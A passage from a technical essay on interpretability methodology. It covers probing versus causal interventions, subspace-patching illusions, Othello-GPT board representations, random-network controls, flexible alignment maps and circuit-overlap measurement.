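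The last state is s XOR n, which is 1 when exactly one of s and n is 1. For these sentences, it is 1 when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. Half the sentences that give a 1 are true and half are false, so sensitivity to truth is 0. But if you know whether the sentence contains "not", you can work out from the state whether it is true. With negation held fixed, sensitivity is therefore I(s; r | n) / H(s | n) = 1.

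| State | Sensitivity to truth | Specificity to truth | Invariance to negation | Sensitivity with negation held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, e) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (s, n) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| s XOR n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing the XOR state only on sentences without "not" would show perfect sensitivity, while testing it on an even mixture of sentences with and without "not" would show none, even though both calculations were correct. Pohl and colleagues make the related point that leaving a feature out of the analysis can mislead. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a neural response to redness will look like a response to ripeness.

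The ratios also depend on what we count as the state. A whole layer holds information about almost everything in the text, so its specificity to truth will be low even if one direction within it responds only to truth. If the state is exactly s, it has no variation left once s is fixed, so the formula for invariance becomes 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. The ratios are therefore better for identifying which kind of evidence a study provides than for ranking candidate representations.

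### Why use takes an intervention

The three ratios depend only on how s, n and r vary together. A researcher could remove every layer after r, and the ratios and the probe's accuracy would stay the same, although the model could no longer answer anything. No probing result can therefore show that later layers use the state. Correlating the state with the model's answers can't show this either. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that receives spillover from the area that does the processing. Its activity correlates with both the stimulus and the behaviour but doesn't contribute to the behaviour.

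The result of an intervention depends on what the later layers do with the state. To test whether the model uses information about a property, Harding asks for an edit that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the way the hypothesis predicts, the model uses the information.

Worse predictions after an edit do not by themselves show that the edit erased the information it targeted. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If an edit erases whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the edited model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but the information about number is evidently intact.

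By this standard, the second invented team hasn't yet tested use, because another probe might still read truth after the deletion. The team could train a new linear probe on the edited activations, delete that probe's direction too, and repeat until linear probes fail. This procedure is called iterative null-space projection. Harding points out that nonlinear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and that the deletions can damage information about other properties. If the model's answers stay the same, the model may be using information the linear probes missed, and if they change, the cause may be the damage to other information.

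Patching in activations from another input avoids some of this, because those activations come from an ordinary run of the model. But Harding points out that the method assumes part of what it should establish. Replacing the state for a false sentence with the state for a true one corrects the state only if the model represented the true sentence correctly.

### Knowing that a part matters without knowing what it does

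Even a clean effect shows only that the model depends on the state. Suppose deleting a direction lowers the accuracy of a model's true-or-false judgements from 95% to 50%. The direction may represent truth, or it may be something that every yes-or-no judgement needs. Researchers could test this by asking the model for other judgements in the same format, such as whether a sentence is in French. If accuracy on those also drops to 50%, the direction probably isn't specific to truth.

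Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream regions. Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a neural network, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's contribution with the later components' response.

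Researchers can narrow down a component's role by predicting which effect an intervention on it should have. Pohl and colleagues describe experiments that stimulated two brain areas while subjects judged motion. Stimulating one area changed the direction subjects perceived, while stimulating the other changed how quickly they reported a direction. Both areas are causally relevant, but the first result suggests a representation of direction and the second a representation of the strength of the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply similar caution to models that refuse harmful requests. If an edit changes how often a model refuses, researchers may claim that editing there changes refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new attempts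 to get round the refusals.

### The dispute over subspace patching

An intervention can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised this problem for subspace patching in their 2023 paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In subspace patching, researchers take only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction and copy it from one run to another.

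Suppose a layer has two entries. The first is 5 for true sentences and −5 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 for every ordinary sentence. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), true sentences score 5 × 0.6 = 3 and false ones score −3, so a probe in this direction separates them perfectly. Patching a false sentence to give it a true sentence's score means raising the score by 6. The patch therefore adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), which moves the activation from (−5, 0) to (−1.4, 4.8). The answer changes because the second entry is now 4.8.

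The probe and intervention results now both indicate that (0.6, 0.8) is the model's representation of truth, yet in ordinary use no information about truth passes through this layer to the answer. Patching the whole activation shows this, because it changes (−5, 0) to (5, 0), which leaves the second entry at 0 and the answer unchanged. Makelov and his co-authors called such cases interpretability illusions and reported examples in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

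Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the technical definition, and that the practical examples came from how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a reason not to dismiss a finding merely because it fits the definition. But it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, so anyone who reports a successful subspace patch should also report the result of patching the whole activation.

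### Good detectors and good levers

If carrying information and being used are separate properties, the best method for finding a concept in a model may not be the best for controlling it. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared methods for doing both in two versions of Google's Gemma-2. The detection task was to recognise text that contained a given concept, and the steering task was to make the model's output express the concept.

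The methods ranked differently for detecting concepts than for steering the model. Taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. Linear probes detected concepts well but were among the weakest methods for steering. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

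A probe can detect a concept well but steer badly if some of its weights only cancel noise. Let t be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, let e be noise, and let the activation be (t + e, e). A probe with the direction (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers t exactly. But turning a false sentence's activation into a true one's requires adding (2, 0), which is a different direction from the probe's. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which contains only noise, and later layers may react to that change.

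### Othello-GPT: the same board under two descriptions

Othello-GPT, a small transformer, has gone through more of these tests than most networks. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million random legal games. It saw only lists of moves, never a board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. It can't simply have memorised the games, because a version trained without games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

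To test for information about the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have one extra layer, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

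Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were right on 99.6% of tiles at the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

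The XOR state explains how this can happen. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. A direction that distinguishes "mine" from "yours" therefore combines colour with whose turn it is, just as the XOR state combines truth with negation. Over a whole game, the direction alone gives little information about colour, but together with the turn it determines the colour. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by combining the two signals, which a linear probe can't do.

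The two papers differed about the form of the representation, not about what information the activations carry, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either description of the board into the other. "Linear" describes a relation between a state and the variable a researcher has chosen. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. For Othello, the rules give a reason to prefer the new variable. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, to find a legal move, a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's.

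A score of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how easy the task is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues report a crude floor of 61.8%, the accuracy of always guessing a tile's most common content at that point in the game. The list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%. The linear probes for "black" and "white" then cover (75.0 − 61.8) / (100 − 61.8) = 35% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and those for "mine" and "yours" cover 99%.

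*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT, so a stricter floor would be higher. The choice of floor can matter a great deal. Garg reanalysed four influential probing studies, including the Othello work, and reports that some of their claims hold against a floor computed from the input text alone, while the text largely explains others.

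### Editing the board

Both teams tested use by editing the board state that their probes read from the activations, then checking the model's moves. For an edited board with N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the model's top N predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe output the new board. Errors averaged 2.68 per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards by memorising games.

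Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one tile. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. These results partly satisfy Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone, because an edit that scrambled neighbouring tiles would have changed the list of legal moves, and the list was almost always right.

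The edits show that the model's representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. But successfully editing one position doesn't show whether black/white or mine/yours is the more natural description for the model, because flipping a disc from black to white also flips it from mine to yours. Better evidence for the relative description, mine/yours, is that a single direction per tile works on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

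Editing one layer is usually not enough, since later layers still receive unedited information from earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which the layers gradually build up the board and use it. Researchers can read the board from one layer but may have to edit several to control it. The vehicle of the representation may therefore be a sequence of states, even though a probe finds the content in each one.

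*MetaOthello* (2026) later compared both the similarity and the use of probe directions in models that had learned more than one version of the game. The directions for the standard game and for a variant called DelFlank were only moderately similar, yet the standard game's probe could edit DelFlank boards about as accurately. Comparing only the directions might have led someone to conclude that the model keeps two separate boards.

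The board's relevance is better established than its role. The model may not always work out the whole board before it derives the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves, such as simpler rules for when few tiles remain empty.

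These details limit what the experiments support. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that "LLMs build world models" and connected this to a qualified claim about understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions support the claim that the network learned a representation of the board that plays a role in predicting moves, and that calling this representation a world model doesn't justify attributing anything more to the network.

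Harding's remaining condition is that the state can be wrong. Her test changes a mistaken state to a correct one. If BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes because a state encoded "verb", then changing that state to "noun", and nothing else, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In Othello-GPT, the edits replaced a correct board with a false one, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the false board. Those edits show how a wrong state would affect the model's moves, but not that wrong states cause its actual mistakes.

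A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could be used to test this, because its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. A researcher could look for misread tiles in those positions, correct them and see whether the model still chooses an illegal move. Finding misread tiles would not be enough to show misrepresentation, because late in the game the probes read the board less accurately even when the model's moves are right. If correcting such a tile improved nothing, the misreading would not count as a misrepresentation by Harding's test.

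## Checking that the method could have given a negative answer

Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT, and their results are persuasive largely because the same kind of probe did far worse on an untrained network. If the probes had done equally well there, their success would have reflected the probes or the game rather than anything the model had learned. The untrained network was a null control, a case that by construction lacks what researchers want to measure.

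A measurement that cannot give a negative answer defines its own target. "The model represents the board" then means only that the procedure returned a high score, which is an unintentional form of Bridgman's operationalism. A negative answer may be impossible because the method finds its target in any network, because researchers select a component by its score and then cite the same score as evidence, or because the method can return only the kind of structure it assumes.

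### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 50 of every 1,000 places even if there is no real effect in any of them.

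*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights were entirely random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found some that were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had never learned anything about films or English.

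The standard correction for multiple tests removes the weak correlations. It doesn't help when a probe scores far above chance on random networks too. In that case, the trained network has to beat the random ones, not just guessing. The paper therefore proposes running the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

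With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if no copy matches the trained network. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies can be enough if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies for each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and averaged BERT's activations over each one. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers outperformed the copies.

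The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT learned anything about sentiment, because the experiment couldn't separate what BERT had learned from what a probe can infer from the words alone. Even in a random network, an average over a sentence probably still reflects which words were in it, and a probe can use words like "wonderful" and "boring" to predict sentiment.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts from for each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the last random layer, R² had fallen to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than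 the randomised ones, which still supports the claim that these layers learned something about geography, but much of the location information the probes found was already in the embeddings.

### Readable dictionaries from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar problem, because researchers often judge them by how easily someone can describe their dictionary features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained embeddings or randomising them too. As a stricter control, they used the trained model but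 gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

They then sampled 100 dictionary features from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the correct tokens were marked in other texts. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

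In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The scores separated the two versions better in small models, where the randomised versions scored worse. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

The features themselves did differ between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and generally stayed lower in randomised ones, where many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "because" is easy to describe, so it can get an excellent score without being evidence of anything the model has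 learned.

Entropy can't replace the description score, since the noise control also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues offer it only as an indirect sign of how abstract a feature is. Their results still undermine the common inference that an SAE with a high average description score has found features the model learned in training.

### Can a finding in a random network be correct?

Many of these results may be correct rather than false positives. A random layer scrambles its input without necessarily destroying much information, so if a probe could detect "boring" in the input, it may well still detect it correctly several random layers later. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Language consists of many items that each occur rarely, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find, and random networks may preserve or even amplify that structure. The SAE may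 then be accurately describing the little that a random network does.

This objection is right about what the activations contain. Under the definition in *Readout Representation*, a random network represents whatever someone can recover from it. But the random network's result shows that the score alone is not evidence of learning. To assess learning, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the trained network's improvement over the random one as the quantity of interest.

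The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose the last layer of the trained Pythia model had predicted locations with an R² of 0.50. That would be 0.12 better than the random layers but only 0.05 better than the embeddings. The first comparison measures how much trained layers differ from random ones, and the second tests whether the layers added anything to the embeddings. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matched to the trained ones resembled the trained model more than the untrained original did, which they suspect is due to the overall size of the weights. Someone who compared the trained model only with the untrained original might therefore mistake a difference in weight size for a sign of learning.

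### Random labels and selectivity

Comparison with a random network tests what training added to the model, but the probe is also trained and may have memorised the answers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes both to identify parts of speech and to do a control task, in which each word has a random label that it keeps in every sentence. "Cat", for example, might always be labelled 7. A probe can't predict these labels from grammar, so it has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

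The first invented team could do something similar. Suppose its sentences all place a city in a country, and each city appears in both true and false sentences. The team tosses a coin for each city and labels every sentence about that city "heads" or "tails". It trains a probe on these labels and tests it on new sentences about the same cities.

| Invented probe | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on coin labels | Selectivity |
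|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| Nonlinear | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate on truth, but it can also learn almost any labelling of the cities. It might have learned from the training sentences that Paris goes with France, in which case it could be accurate even if the model doesn't encode that fact. The linear probe is much less able to do this, so its 96% accuracy is better evidence about the model.

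Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. A selective probe still doesn't show that the model learned or uses the information, since a probe on a random network might also be selective.

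### When the search score is also the evidence

A search can produce a good score by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 directions that have nothing to do with truth, and each one classifies 100 sentences no better than independent coin tosses would. A direction gets 50 right on average, but there is about an 83% chance that at least one gets 65 or more, and the researcher will notice that one. Its score is high because the researcher tried so many directions, so it isn't evidence that the direction has anything to do with truth. On 100 new sentences, the same direction would get 50 right on average.

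Testing on new sentences is enough to expose this kind of luck, but it may not be enough when the search can create the result it is meant to detect. This sometimes happens in distributed alignment search, which researchers use to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They train a map to make the network and the algorithm match, then report how well the two match on new inputs.

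One test task uses four items, split into a left pair and a right pair. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. The proposed algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the items A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". Replacing the left result with the one from an input whose left pair doesn't match changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", because neither pair now counts as matching.

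Researchers then try the same swap inside the network, copying the part of the activations that supposedly holds the left result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Because the left result may be spread over many entries, the method first passes the activations through a reversible map, swaps part of the output, and then reverses the map. Training adjusts the map to make the swaps succeed. In the original method, the map could do little more than rotate the activations.

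### How to align almost any network with any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as the possible strings of text do.
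- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare entry in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for most practical cases, though they concede that the second and third can fail in some settings. They also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

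The proof builds something like a lookup table. For example, a network might compute whether two bits are equal, using a layer with two entries. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first entry is 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the second is always 0. Later layers do not use the second entry. They output "equal" when the first is 1 or 4 and "different" when it is 2 or 3. The proposed algorithm copies the first bit into a variable *v* and then compares *v* with the second bit.

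Our map rewrites each activation as the value of *v* together with the number of the input. For example, the activation (1, 0) becomes "*v* = 0, input 1". Swapping in *v* = 1 from another input gives "*v* = 1, input 1", a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map has to convert this combination back into an activation. Ordinary runs don't determine which one, so we can choose any activation not already assigned to another combination, and we choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

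| Original input | *v* after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activation we choose | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | Different | (2, 1) | Different |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Equal | (4, 1) | Equal |
| (1, 0) | 0 | Equal | (1, 1) | Equal |
| (1, 1) | 0 | Different | (3, 1) | Different |

Every swap succeeds, giving 100% accuracy. But we had to work out the algorithm's answers ourselves to fill in the table, so the perfect score reflects what we put into the map. We could align the same layer just as well with an algorithm that copies the second bit instead. The example also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. Distinct activations let the map recover the input, the spare entry provides space to store the input's number, and the third condition guarantees an activation for each answer we need.

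Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, since the theorem proves only that one exists. They used a small network that performs the four-item task with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, alignment was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the intermediate results in an accessible form there. With flexible nonlinear maps, alignment was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% on an untrained network. One other algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to even their nonlinear map having too little capacity.

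They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models. The maps even reached 100% on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the problem extends beyond the networks the theorem covers.

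The maps succeeded on test sentences that weren't in their training data, but the alignment failed when a map was trained on one set of names and tested on another. Held-out inputs are therefore a useful control only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a memorised table fail.

### Would simpler maps solve the problem?

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that, with enough freedom in matching physical states to computational ones, even a rock could count as running any finite program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss such triviality arguments in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask which mappings we should allow, and warn that looser rules may permit too many claims about representation. They argue that the issue is best approached through generalisation and prediction, which fits the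 failure on new names.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely during training. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, so success with linear maps can't by itself establish that assumption. Researchers who use probes have long argued over the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity without settling it.

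Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map on a Pythia model to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and a competent model shouldn't follow one. The map, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions, still produced strong effects by linking a direction that distinguished "man" from "woman" to another that favoured "is" or "are". The illusion resembles the one Makelov and his co-authors described, but here the first direction may carry information that the model uses for other tasks, and the second may be active in ordinary runs.

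That rule about gender is not one anyone would seriously propose, so the researchers also tested a more plausible case. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it should carry a one into the tens column. Using the same kind of map, they found two dimensions that seemed to hold the carry, because swapping in "no carry" tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting both dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

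With random digits, 45% of such sums involve a carry, so losing the carry should have done far more damage. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that the model may have compensated for the deletion, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally depend on those two dimensions. Successful swaps couldn't have revealed this, because the search had selected the dimensions for how well swapping them worked. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. Circuit searches carry a similar risk when researchers choose connections that preserve a behaviour and then cite how much of it they preserve, since several different circuits may pass the same test.

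### What an autoencoder's design allows it to find

Making an overly flexible method more rigid can keep it from finding too much, but may also make it miss what is there. Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues showed in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each sparse autoencoder design is built on assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, and can miss concepts arranged in other ways.

A common design, the ReLU autoencoder, turns a dictionary feature on when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. The feature is therefore on everywhere to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places cold, mild and hot weather at −2, 0 and 2 along a line. A feature that is on above 1 responds only to hot weather, and one that is on below −1 responds only to cold weather. But no single feature can respond only to mild weather, because any feature that is on at 0 is also on at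 −2 or 2.

A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the *k* features with the largest weighted sums. Suppose it uses no thresholds, and the model places faint praise at (1, 1) and strong praise at (3, 3). Every sum is three times as large for strong praise, so the ranking stays the same and the same features turn on, only more strongly. No feature responds to only one kind of praise. The autoencoder also keeps the same number of features for every input, although some concepts vary along many more dimensions than others.

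Hindupur and colleagues tested several autoencoder designs on synthetic data, on real model activations with some structure added, and on natural data. The designs failed to recover concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. The researchers then built an autoencoder whose features respond to activations near a stored point rather than beyond a boundary, and it found concepts that the others missed. In the weather example, a mild-weather feature would need only a stored point at 0. The researchers don't claim that their design is right for every network, and their results suggest that no single design would be right for all of them.

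Comparing with random networks wouldn't reveal this problem, because a ReLU autoencoder with no feature for mild weather could still do much better on a trained network than on a random one. Retraining the autoencoder wouldn't necessarily reveal it either, because every run relies on the same assumption, though the features may differ. Researchers need a positive control, such as planting a concept with a known arrangement in the activations and checking whether the autoencoder finds it. Without one, a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

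### Matching the control to the claim

Each control removes a particular alternative explanation, so the right choice depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

| Control | What researchers do | Claim it tests | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network | Training produced what the method found | The model may not use it |
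| Random labels | Retrain the probe or map on arbitrary labels | The score doesn't come from memorising | The information may come straight from the input |
| Random directions | Make the same edit along directions chosen at random | This direction matters more than others | The edit may work through an unusual pathway |
| Held-out method | Test a consequence that the search didn't optimise, using a different instrument | The finding doesn't depend on one score or one set of assumptions | Both methods may share an assumption |

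A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually carries very little of the variation in the activations, so deleting it may do almost nothing in any model. A fairer comparison uses random directions that carry about as much variation as the direction being tested.

The second invented team needs controls too, although its result was negative. If deleting comparable random directions also changes about 4 answers in 1,000, the probe's direction has no special effect on the answers. But the team must also check that its deletion procedure could have detected an effect, for example by deleting a direction that the answers are known to depend on, such as one in the last layer that directly favours "True" over "False". If 996 of the 1,000 answers still don't change, the experiment couldn't have given a positive result, and the team can't conclude that the model doesn't use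 the information.

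## Measuring whether methods find the same circuit

Testing a finding with a second method helps only if researchers can say how closely the two results match. This is hard for the invented teams, because a probe returns an accuracy and a deletion experiment returns a number of changed answers. Circuits are easier to compare because every method of finding one returns a list of parts of the network, so researchers can count how many parts two lists share. But two lists can share many parts for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour researchers are studying.

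### Overlap beyond chance

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes 144 heads. Suppose a method based on patching selects 26 of them for some behaviour, a method based on gradients selects 24, and 20 heads are on both lists. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

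The two lists contain 26 + 24 − 20 = 30 distinct heads, 20 of which are on both, so the overlap is 20/30 = 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no heads in common to 1 for identical lists.

Random lists would also share some heads. If the gradient method had picked its 24 heads blindly, each would have had a 26/144 chance of being on the other list, so the lists would have shared about 4.3 heads. The overlap would then have been about 4.3/45.7 = 0.09. One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the methods cover:

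(0.667 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.63

The overlap between lists of different lengths can't reach 1, however. If all 24 heads had been among the 26, the overlap would have been 24/26 = 0.92. Using that as the maximum gives a corrected score of 0.69.

Chance matters much more when the lists are long. Two random lists of 100 heads would overlap by 0.53, so 0.67 would be a modest result for methods that select that many. Chance overlap also depends on which heads the random lists are drawn from. If both methods tend to select heads in the last four layers whatever the behaviour, a fairer comparison draws both lists from those 48 heads. Random lists of 26 and 24 would then share 13 heads and overlap by 13/37 = 0.35.

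### The indirect-object circuit

The number 26 comes from a real circuit, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One example opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such examples. The researchers proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other, and that 26 attention heads carry out most of this process.

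They traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with what it would have sent for another sentence, here one with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, that path matters. Three late heads had a strong positive effect on the output. They attended mostly to the correct name, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers then patched the paths into these "name mover" heads and found four earlier heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". They repeated this process back towards the input.

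The finished circuit has seven kinds of head. One kind, the "backup name movers", does little in ordinary runs but starts copying the name when researchers disable the regular name movers. A method that disables heads one at a time would probably give the backups low scores, while one that disables the regular name movers first would give them high scores, so two sound methods can return different lists of heads.

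Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is working normally. To measure it, they replace the outputs of the heads outside the circuit. Replacing them with zeros can disrupt later parts of the model, which may rely on a head's usual output even when it carries no information about the names. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. Suppose the whole model prefers the right name by 4 points, and a circuit preserves all 4 when the other heads output their averages but only 2 when they output zeros. The circuit's faithfulness would be 100% or 50%, depending on the replacement.

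The averages also depend on which sentences researchers choose. In every indirect-object sentence one name appears twice, so an average over such sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Later work showed that the choice of replacement and similar decisions can change faithfulness scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite several papers that found this, including *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). They add that for indirect-object sentences, which heads appear necessary can depend on whether one swaps the two names or alters the sentence template.

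### Several circuits, several methods

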